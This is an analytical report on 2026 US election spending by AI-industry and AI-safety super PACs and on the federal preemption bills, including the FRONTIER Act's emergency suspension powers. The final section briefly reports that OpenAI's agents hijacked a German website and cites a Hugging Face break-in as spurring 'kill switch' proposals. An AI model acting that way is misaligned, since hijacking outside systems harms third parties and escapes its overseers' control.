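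Two similar figures combine money for and against Bores. The tracker's $18.9 million on June 22 includes only Think Big's money against him and Jobs and Democracy's money for him, while Rogelberg's $27 million includes all the committees.

Former mayor Michael Bloomberg also put about $10 million into a super PAC supporting Lasher. Including Think Big's spending, outside money against Bores totaled about $18 million, compared with $19 million for him. Together, the groups spent about $37 million on a primary in which 107,890 people voted, or more than $340 per ballot.

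### What the polls can and cannot show

Some early polls came from groups with a stake in the race. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* identified the sponsors of three of them.

| Dates in 2026 | Who paid | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 22–25 | Leading the Future | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| February 25–March 2 | George Conway's campaign | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% |
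| February 26–27 | Public First Action | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| May 16–17 | Emerson College and the TV station PIX11 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% |
| May 27–June 1 | AARP (voters aged 50 and over only) | 21% | 32% | 9% | 13% |
| June 23 | Official result | 35% | 39% | 11% | 6% |

Conway, a lawyer and prominent critic of Trump, was also a leading candidate. His campaign had no obvious reason to help Leading the Future, yet its poll also put Bores at 11%. Public First Action's poll, taken the same week, put Bores in first place at 20%. That gap is too wide to be chance alone, so the pollsters must have reached different kinds of voters or asked about the candidates differently.

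Emerson College Polling found Bores at 20% in May. If Public First Action's February poll was right, he had gained nothing in almost three months of attacks and counterattacks. If Leading the Future's was right, his support had nearly doubled. The two polls therefore support opposite accounts of what the early ads did, and each weakens its own sponsor's account. Brad Carson of Public First claimed that Bores led despite the attacks, but if Bores's support was flat from February to May, a backlash against the ads is unlikely to have raised it.

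AARP (2026), an advocacy group for older Americans, surveyed only voters aged 50 and over, so comparing its poll with Emerson's cannot show whether support changed. The AARP poll suggests that Lasher was much stronger among older Democrats.

### Four explanations for one result

Lasher won with 41,940 votes, or 38.9%, to Bores's 37,637, or 34.9%. He beat Bores by 4,303 votes.

On its face, Leading the Future succeeded, since it had said it would stop Bores from reaching Congress and he lost. NOTUS counted the result as one of the group's first victories in a competitive election. Bores was also the only one of the 11 candidates backed by Public First to lose, according to a CNBC article reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, which had opposed the RAISE Act, dismissed the advocates' efforts to find good news in the result, saying, "You only need to spin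 when you don't succeed." His comment was about Public First's loss and does not show that Think Big's ads caused it.

Nathan Calvin of Encode argued the reverse, telling Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. The published polls cannot confirm this, because they begin in February, three months after the group named him as a target. The lowest had him at 9% in early February, but it came from the firm that Leading the Future used later that month, and Public First's own poll implies that he started much higher.

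Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, also suggested that the plan had backfired. He thought one could reasonably argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores, since Lasher wanted a moratorium on building data centers and Bores did not. Ball's view is more persuasive than Calvin's because he had less reason to flatter the advocates. But he was judging the industry's choice of opponent, not whether its ads had won Bores votes.

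A more ordinary explanation for Lasher's win is that Nadler, who held the seat, had chosen him as his successor. Lasher had worked for Nadler, Bloomberg and Hochul, and all three endorsed him. Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* dates Nadler's endorsement to February 9. By early March, prediction markets had Lasher well ahead, though Leading the Future's own poll still had him at 6%. Endorsements from familiar politicians may have counted for more than usual because the candidates agreed on most issues. When an interviewer asked Bores to name a policy on which he disagreed with Lasher, he could not.

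This account also has a weakness, since Leading the Future's poll found no sign of a rise for Lasher two weeks after Nadler's endorsement. The endorsement may have taken time to reach busy voters, or it may have needed Bloomberg's money to publicize it. Lasher also did unexpectedly well on the Upper East Side, which Bores represented in the Assembly. Bloomberg's ads or Think Big's could explain that.

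Rogelberg's article describes the race as a loss for both networks, because Leading the Future defeated one supporter of AI regulation but got another, and Public First missed its chance to elect a champion. Lasher encouraged this view in his victory speech, telling the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. The description fits the industry better than the advocates. Carson had called Lasher "very good on AI issues" and said, "We win either way." He said this before the vote, so it was not an excuse for losing, but he may have been lowering expectations. If he meant it, it is hard to see why the network spent so much of its money on a choice between two acceptable candidates, unless it too was mainly sending a message to other politicians.

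### Why one race cannot settle it

These explanations can be true together. The attack may have brought Bores the money and attention that made him a serious contender, then turned enough voters against him to make him lose. If about 2,150 of Lasher's voters had chosen Bores, he would have won. That is 2% of the people who voted, and a well-financed ad campaign, a popular congressman's endorsement or $10 million from Bloomberg could each have moved that many. Any of them might have decided the race without being the main reason people voted for Lasher.

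A series of polls with the same method, starting before November, would show whether Bores rose after the attack began and whether he fell after the large ad purchases in June. A survey of people who voted could ask which ads they remembered and whether they knew who paid for them. If voters who knew about the AI super PAC moved toward Bores while those who remembered only the Palantir charge moved away, Calvin and the industry would each be partly right. Think Big probably has private polling on some of this, but it would have little reason to publish a result that embarrassed it.

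Even good data from this district could not show what Think Big's ads would have done without a response, because the attack brought in the pro-Bores committees, as Larsen himself said. Nadler's endorsement and Public First's first spending also came within weeks of each other. Researchers would need many races, some with attacks and some without, to separate these effects. Moore (2026), in *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, concluded that it was unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt Bores's chances of winning.

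### Did it frighten other legislators?

Leading the Future's bet depended on how politicians elsewhere reacted. Before the vote, Bores warned in The Nation that his defeat would have a "chilling effect" in every statehouse and congressional office, and his supporters' appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that it would make politicians less likely to pass AI laws. After he lost, Bores said the industry had set the wrong example and had learned "how ready people are to push back". Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", according to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Their later view may have been right, but they had good reason to exaggerate the danger while raising money and to play it down afterward.

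Few other legislators have said publicly what they learned from the race. Lasher promised to regulate AI in the speech in which he dismissed both networks. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won his state Senate primary the same night and told Axios, "The chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't." Neither case is a good test of whether legislators fear AI super PACs, because Lasher had just won with the support of a popular congressman and a billionaire, and no AI super PAC is known to have attacked Fiefia.

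Statements are also a poor way to find legislators who were deterred, because someone who drops a bill to avoid $8 million of hostile ads will not announce it. Bores claimed Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI. That would be the clearest sign of deterrence, but he did not name the leaders, and they may have thought voters cared more about prices.

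Legislators' actions are somewhat more informative. On June 16, a week before the primary and while Think Big's ads were running, 203 state legislators from both parties signed the letter opposing a federal ban on state AI laws. Signing a group letter is much safer than sponsoring the country's best-known AI safety law, so the letter shows only that the threat had not silenced legislators in general. A better test would be whether ambitious politicians kept volunteering to lead on AI safety laws.

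The attackers' behavior supports the same conclusion. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to target another candidate with such a campaign, and by December 1, Bores was still the only candidate Think Big had spent money to oppose. A threat is weaker if politicians do not expect the group to carry it out again. Leading the Future's election-night statement did not celebrate Bores's defeat or mention his name, and it praised "strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this as a sign that the group knew it had not caused the defeat, although the group may only have wanted to avoid provoking Lasher, who was about to enter Congress.

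Politicians considering an AI bill could also see that Bores had received help. But Carson's promise to stand by others who backed AI safeguards may be hard to keep. Spending on Bores made up about four fifths of everything Jobs and Democracy had spent on elections by December, and the committee had only $670,000 left at the end of September. Leading the Future's committees still had about $51 million in July, according to Citation Needed. Public First could protect one candidate at this cost, but it would have needed far more money to protect several at once.

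## The other 2026 races

Outside New York's 12th district, Leading the Future spent its money trying to elect sympathetic candidates, and Public First mostly did the same for its own allies. Their first contests were the March primaries in Texas, North Carolina and Illinois.

### The primaries

The table shows the networks' main spending in those states, with each network's total for each candidate over the whole cycle. The figures come from tracker pages, including Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* and *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, except the one for Laurie Buckhout, which comes from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

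| House district | Candidate | Network | Spending | Primary result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas 35th | Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Public First | $1.49 million | Won |
| Texas 9th | Alexandra Mealer (R) | Public First | $0.90 million | Won |
| Texas 19th | Tom Sell (R) | Leading the Future | At least $0.58 million | Won after a runoff |
| North Carolina 4th | Valerie Foushee (D) | Public First | $1.62 million | Won |
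| North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future | $0.51 million | Won |
| Illinois 2nd | Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | Leading the Future | $1.43 million | Lost |
| Illinois 8th | Melissa Bean (D) | Leading the Future | $1.14 million | Won |

Leading the Future's candidates also won in Texas's 8th and 10th districts, according to Transformer. By the summer, 25 of the group's 28 candidates had won their primaries, two had yet to face voters and only Jackson had lost, according to a CNBC article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office. Sell must have won his runoff.

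The two networks picked candidates differently. Transformer's list of the 16 Democrats whom Leading the Future's Democratic arm had supported by December 1 includes 11 sitting House members and 3 former ones. Incumbents rarely lose primaries, so most of this money probably went toward earning goodwill with people who would have been in Congress anyway.

Public First took more risks, at least with Republicans. About 70% of what its Republican arm spent supporting candidates was for people who had never served in Congress. Newcomers who win with a group's help may be grateful for it, but they have no voting record in Congress, so the network had to trust what they told it about AI.

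Both networks supported Kevin Hern, a Republican congressman running for the Senate in Oklahoma. Public First spent $808,000 on him. Leading the Future had spent $221,000 by June 11, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Both networks can therefore count his primary win as a success, although they can't both be right about how he would vote on preemption.

### Scott Wiener and the state legislatures

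Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, ran for a House seat in San Francisco. Citation Needed lists no spending against him by Leading the Future, although he was an obvious target for anyone hoping to deter legislators from pursuing frontier AI laws.

California held its primary three weeks before New York's, so the network was not reacting to Bores's result when it first left Wiener alone. He may have looked too hard to beat in his home city. Still, other legislators could see from his race that writing such a law does not always lead to an attack.

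Wiener won in November. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the advocacy group Higher Ground Institute, lists him among Public First's winners. But the network's Democratic arm had reported no spending on his race by December 1. The known support he received from that side was direct donations from Anthropic employees.

The industry also spent on state legislative seats, which matter because state legislatures wrote all the frontier AI laws now in force. Meta's $65 million for state elections is not far below the $79 million that all AI super PACs spent on Congress. State legislative campaigns usually cost much less than congressional ones, so Meta's money could go further. The trackers used here follow federal races, so their win rates don't measure how well Meta did.

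### November 3

The $79 million went to 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan, citing Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch. Sledge found that the networks put $50.7 million into primaries and that, as of late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. With that much left, it must have chosen to stay out of most close races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despises data centers and AI systems that nobody asked for.

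A less embarrassing explanation is that a network seeking votes from both parties has reason to avoid the races that decide control of Congress, because helping one side there angers the other. Safe incumbents will be in office whichever party wins the majority. But Leading the Future did enter the South Carolina Senate race, so avoiding such contests cannot have been a firm rule.

In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. This is stronger evidence than the same remark from a critic, because OpenAI's president was one of Leading the Future's largest donors, but Altman also had a reason to distance the company from an unpopular campaign.

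The network's largest general-election expense was its support for Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. American Mission and a new committee, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting her. Building the Future, which existed to help candidates who favor data centers, began advertising only in mid-October. By then, Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, was running ads that called her "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about a data center than about living costs, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Andrews won the election. Published totals for AI money spent supporting Graham range from $3.2 million to $5.2 million, probably because the trackers copied the filings on different dates.

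In North Carolina, a Democratic ad attacked Buckhout for receiving help from an AI super PAC, according to Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026). Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her, more than Leading the Future had spent to get her nominated. She lost to the incumbent, Don Davis.

The next table gives both networks' reported results outside the safe seats, following Gage. Some of the spending dates from the primaries.

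| Candidate | Race | Network | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana 1st | Leading the Future | $0.59 million | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | $0.51 million | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz (D) | Florida 25th | Leading the Future | $0.31 million | Won |
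| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Texas 35th | Public First | $1.49 million | Lost |
| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama 2nd | Public First | $0.96 million | Lost |
| Alexandra Mealer (R) | Texas 9th | Public First | $0.90 million | Lost |
| Scott Singer (R) | Florida 25th | Public First | $0.86 million | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska Senate | Public First | $0.26 million | Won |
| Manny Rutinel (D) | Colorado 8th | Public First | $0.60 million, against his opponent | Won |
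| Brian Poindexter (D) | Ohio 7th | Public First | $0.57 million | Won |
| Bob Brooks (D) | Pennsylvania 7th | Public First | $0.26 million | Won |

The Colorado figure is too low. Before the primary, the Latino Victory Fund spent $1 million supporting Rutinel and $1 million opposing his Democratic rival, Shannon Bird. Public First had paid the fund, but the payment did not have to appear in public filings until after the vote, according to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*. This was legal, but it kept voters from knowing that a group concerned with AI was behind the ads.

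A smaller pro-industry group, Alliance for a Better Future, supported Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas, all of whom lost. It spent about $1 million for Mike Rogers in Michigan and $810,000 for Susan Collins in Maine.

### How to read a win rate

Super PACs like to publish the share of their races that they won. After the election a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future copied, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted slightly differently and separated the races that were in doubt from the rest:

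- Where Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favorite, it won 74 of 74.
- In competitive races, it won 10 of 18.

In total, 84 of the 92 candidates won, or 91%. In competitive races, the rate was 56%. The 74 easy wins raise the overall rate by 35 points, though those candidates would probably have won without help.

To apply this test, someone independent has to decide, before the result is known, which races are in doubt. Citation Needed's *Elections* uses Cook Political Report ratings as of October 20 for the Senate and October 23 for the House. In *Election results*, White treats a general election as competitive if Cook rated it a toss-up or leaning toward one party.

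A win rate also counts every race equally. The crypto industry spent more than $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, the most it has ever spent on one race, and Brown won. That counts as one loss out of 93 in Fairshake's record. Measured by spending, the network did much worse, because about half of its $154.5 million backed losing candidates. It lost three of its four competitive general elections. The fourth was in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent running against Ricketts.

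Even the 56% win rate may not show that Fairshake's money had an effect. Its candidates won ten of 18 races, but if the two sides were evenly matched, a donor whose money changed nothing would still back about nine winners.

### The AI networks by the same test

In an early summary, White reported that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. That count combines the two industries, and about $64 million of the $74.7 million she found on the losing side was crypto money in Ohio.

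Leading the Future alone spent $37.3 million across 50 races, according to Citation Needed. It lost at least four of them (Jackson, Graham, Flint and Buckhout), so its overall win rate is at most 92%, about the rate Fairshake boasted of. It won none of the three competitive general elections on White's list. Counting Moskowitz, whose Florida district is not on her list, it won one of four.

The network spent about $7.7 million, a fifth of its money, on the four failures. It spent another fifth attacking Bores, who did lose. Much of the rest went to candidates who were likely to win anyway. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) gives a lower total for pro-industry groups, $29 million, which seems to leave out the attack on Bores.

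Public First's candidates had won ten of eleven primaries, or 91%, by the summer. By December its two party arms had spent money in 14 races and lost at least five, for a final win rate of at most 64%. Bores lost his primary, and four Republicans whom the network had helped to nominate lost in November.

Whether those four count as failures depends on what the money was for. Public First succeeded if it wanted to choose the Republican nominee in De La Cruz's district, but the $1.49 million it spent did not gain it an ally in Congress. Gaining an ally is the better test for a group that wants to change federal law.

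Public First won four of the eight general elections in the table. Only three of those races, in Alabama, Colorado and Nebraska, are also on White's list of competitive races, and Public First won two of them. With so few races, one different result would change either rate a lot. Public First did better than Leading the Future where the outcome was in doubt, but these results can't show that its money or its position on AI was the reason.

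### What a Democratic year explains

Democrats had one of their best elections since Watergate. Hashim (2026) reported in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that on the morning after the vote they were on course for as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. They won in Texas, Kansas and South Carolina, which almost nobody had expected.

All four Democrats in the table of general elections won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, so party alone predicts 11 of the 12 results. The network that backed each candidate is a much worse predictor. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future backed the Democrat and Public First backed the Republican, and the Democrat won there too.

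A wave also makes a losing streak less surprising. If Republicans had even odds in close races, a network that backed three of them would lose all three one time in eight. If Republicans were losing four close races in five, it would lose all three about half the time. Leading the Future's three defeats are therefore weak evidence that voters were punishing candidates for AI money in particular. The network exposed itself to the wave by spending more to support Republicans ($18.8 million) than Democrats ($10.3 million).

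The same caution applies to the most impressive record on the other side. In the general election, Tomorrow Together opposed six candidates and Guardrails Alliance opposed five, and all of them lost. Both groups opposed Jon Husted in Ohio, so the 11 wins involve ten candidates, nine of them Republicans in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so the national swing cannot explain his defeat. His loss is the best evidence that the opposition made a difference, but a single incumbent can lose for many reasons.

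Newsweek scored members of Congress on their AI records and found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose were "boosters", its term for supporters of rapid AI development. The finding would mean more if it showed that Republicans who weren't boosters survived in equally close districts. Republicans generally favor data centers much more than Democrats do, so voters who rejected Republicans for any reason would also have voted out many boosters. Only two of the five defeated Republican senators had booster scores.

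Big donors with other causes also lost that night. Gioino (2026) reports in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. The AI networks' losses look less distinctive beside these results.

Tech Oversight counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with ads about holding the industry to account, compared with two such ads between 2020 and 2024. Campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them, so Democrats evidently thought this one would help. Most of these ads were about data centers, living costs or corruption, though some warned about AI's dangers. Hiscott and Hendrycks concluded that AI's effect on the congressional results was unclear, since more voters cited other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

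### The votes on data centers

Local ballot measures showed voters' views on data centers more clearly than candidate races did, because no candidate or party was attached to the question. By Gage's count, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. Almost half of the measures were in Ohio. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

The votes in these 41 places may overstate opposition elsewhere, because a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where residents are already angry about a project. Even so, a good year for Democrats does not easily explain why data centers lost in 40 of them. Gage describes data centers as the issue on which left-wing critics of the industry and Trump's populist supporters vote together.

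These votes could restrain AI companies more directly than many state AI laws. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-center capacity. Developers without enough computing power may have to train fewer or smaller models.

A town can refuse a data center because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills without having a view on whether the models trained there are safe. The company may also build somewhere else. AI safety advocates gained evidence that voters will restrict the industry when asked, but not a mandate for audits or limits on dangerous models.

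### What the networks said afterwards

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reported. Brad Carson said, "We showed our might." Public First's claim is fair for South Carolina, where the industry spent the most in the general election and lost, but it fits less well with the group's own losses. Carson's claim is hard to reconcile with a network that spent well over half its money on Bores.

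Leading the Future said it was committed to "a multi-cycle effort" and that "2028 will show who actually cares". Nobody can check that yet, but the $20 million it kept makes its promise to continue believable. Many safe-seat winners also have reason to take the network's calls.

The election hurt Public First's hopes of building support in both parties. Ricketts kept his seat, but the network's best-funded Republican newcomers will not be in Congress. If Democrats finish with 56 senators, they will still need four Republicans to get most bills through the Senate.

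## The House bill and the fate of preemption in 2026

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill overriding state AI laws. According to Arnold and Bullock, he finally persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities, had moved her to join.

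On June 4, 2026, together with two more members from each party, they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. In an op-ed the same day, they argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

### A three-year freeze in exchange for audits

The House bill would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could still have regulated how people use or deploy the models.

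Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office listed among the affected laws a California law that makes developers post summaries of their training data and part of the state's law on marking AI-generated content. Her office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The draft gave that word no separate meaning, and the states would have lost those laws too, though their attorneys general could have enforced the federal replacement.

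Unlike the 2025 moratorium, this draft included federal rules. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements. The largest companies would also have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also lists incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

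On frontier safety, this was more than any state had obtained, including Illinois with its yearly audit.

### Who rejected it

Safety groups rejected the offer anyway. Brad Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. His group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), had begun running ads in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

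Carson had said that preemption would be natural once the federal government had a comprehensive approach, so he evidently did not think the House bill provided one. One reason was that states would have been unable to respond to new problems in AI development for three years, a long time in this field, and could not count on Congress to respond for them.

Critics also thought the freeze would reach further than its sponsors said. For example, a state might forbid chatbots from discussing self-harm with children and call this a rule about deployment, since it concerns what the product does when a child uses it. But a company may have to retrain its model to comply, and its lawyers could argue that the law regulates development. The draft contained nothing on protecting children, which Obernolte wanted to leave to separate bills, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of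 Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. If a court had accepted the company's argument, states could have lost their child-safety rules without getting federal ones to replace them.

Labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, Tech Times reports. From the right, Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The letter from 203 state legislators followed on June 16. In Jung (2026), *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom argued that overriding state laws would take a bipartisan compromise. Obernolte had reached a compromise with only a few Democrats.

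### A smaller target with no end date

The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments and narrowing the preemption clause, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. On July 23 the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which kept the parts of the draft on frontier models. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees.

The new clause would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. A savings clause, which lists what a law leaves alone, protected four kinds of state rules:

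- laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud;
- rules for the people and businesses that deploy or use AI;
- laws protecting minors;
- rules on what the state itself buys and uses.

This met most of the objections state officials had raised in June. California's law on training data would probably have survived, because it isn't about catastrophic risk. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples. The summary does not mention the three-year limit either. For AI safety advocates, the narrower bill was worse than the draft in two ways, since it singled out the laws they had worked hardest for and had no expiry date.

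Even the word "new" was ambiguous. If it meant obligations imposed after the bill passed, the three existing laws could have stayed in force, but states could not have added to them. If it meant any obligation beyond the federal duties, the bill would have displaced those laws. The summary's list of targets suggests the second reading, though a court would start from the bill's text.

In exchange, the bill offered federal powers that no state had. It sorted companies that train frontier models into tiers by revenue and by how much they had spent on AI development over three years. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending would have to publish a framework and undergo an annual compliance audit. A developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", an outside body licensed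 by the Commerce Department. Unlike Illinois's auditors, that body would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it.

If the outside body found that a catastrophe might be imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one, and could renew a suspension only on new evidence. Defying such an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. Ordinary violations could cost $1 million per day, so a developer that ignored its framework for a month could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

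Besides relief from state law, developers would have gained the right to demand a hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order, and then to appeal to a federal court. No other federal official could have restricted a model on the same grounds. Arnold and Bullock had argued in June that Congress needed to fix a system in which officials relied on legally doubtful powers never designed for frontier AI and companies got no due process.

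The technology-policy group Public Knowledge supported the bill. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* credited the sponsors with improving on the draft but objected to the preemption clause and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

### The floor

On September 16, while senators were negotiating their own bill, ARI and other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders. They asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal floor that left states free to go further (ARI, 2026). Encode, Consumer Reports, Public Knowledge and the conservative Institute for Family Studies signed the letter.

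Trahan adopted the last of these demands on November 19, sixteen days after the election. Her revision changed the July clause to "floor preemption", which would let state laws more protective than the bill survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By November 29 she had published only a summary of the revision. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three main proposals before Congress in December, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

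| | Draft, June 4 | FRONTIER Act, July 23 | Revision, November 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws preempted | Those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Those adding duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting | Those less protective than the federal rules |
| How long | Three years | No end date in the sponsors' summary | No end date reported |
| What developers must do | Publish frameworks, report incidents, protect whistleblowers; audits twice a year for the largest | Publish frameworks, report incidents, undergo annual audits; outside judgment of risk for the largest | Undergo evaluations set up by a Commerce Department regulator |
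| Who enforces | State attorneys general keep a role | The US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in; emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce | The government can block dangerous models; full bill text not out by November 29 |

Trahan presented the revision as "her updated" bill, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. In July, Obernolte had promoted the bill partly because it would prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to his office. A federal floor would not prevent that patchwork, so the revision removed a main reason for a Republican like him to support the bill.

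The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, claims that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. Even if the estimate is right, it supports a federal ceiling on state AI rules rather than a floor, because a floor would still let states pass the laws that CCIA blames for slowing adoption.

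### Who decides which law protects more

A floor is easy to apply when two laws differ by one number, such as a deadline. It is much harder to apply when each law is stricter in a different way. For example, a federal rule might require developers to report harmful incidents within 72 hours, while a state gives them 15 days but also requires them to report near misses.

One solution is to compare the laws provision by provision. Developers would then have to meet the federal deadline for harmful incidents and still report near misses to the state. Another is to compare the laws as a whole, which means deciding whether faster reporting matters more than broader reporting. Companies could also dispute what counts as protection. If a state required them to publish full audit reports while federal law let them remove security details, the state would call its rule more transparent. A developer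 could reply that publishing those details helps hackers, so the federal rule protects people better.

Unless Congress names someone else, courts would decide whether a state's law fell below the floor. A developer facing a state fine could argue that it did, much as companies could have disputed which child-safety laws the failed Blackburn–Cruz compromise spared. Judges in different parts of the country might disagree for years, and state legislatures would have to vote on bills without knowing whether they would stand as law.

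Congress could instead give the decision to the Commerce Department, which would be quicker. But Trump ordered that department to list "onerous" state AI laws, and an official who dislikes a state's law could find that it protects nobody. Under the Clean Air Act, California decides whether its car emissions standards are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones. It then needs a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency, which can refuse only on limited grounds. A similar rule for AI would favor the states without letting them make the final decision.

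So advocates can't judge how much they have won by whether a bill is called a "floor". If a bill let states keep stronger laws but left the Commerce Department to decide which laws were stronger, very few might survive under a hostile administration.

### Two bills that go further

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the day of Trahan's revision. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling", with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said it would leave room for "Utah and other states" to write safeguards. Her support for state power is notable because the White House had opposed Utah's own frontier bill nine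 months earlier, although she was the draft's only Republican sponsor.

By early December the outline had become a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues report that it would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended things their models do to other people, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would not start for 18 months.

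Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would be much stricter than any of the three state laws.

All three federal bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call the absence of preemption "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". None of the bills had become law by December 4.

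### What moved the text

The first change, from the June draft to the July bill, followed seven weeks of objections and cannot have come from the election. The sponsors dropped the parts of the freeze that had angered the widest group of opponents and kept the part that had angered mainly AI safety advocates.

The Hugging Face break-in and the incidents that followed instead built support in Congress for letting the government shut down risky models. Other members proposed this on July 23, the day H.R. 9925 reached the House, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). In early September, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website in May, according to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026). By October, even Brett Guthrie, the Republican committee chairman who had kept working toward preemption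 after the 2025 vote, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

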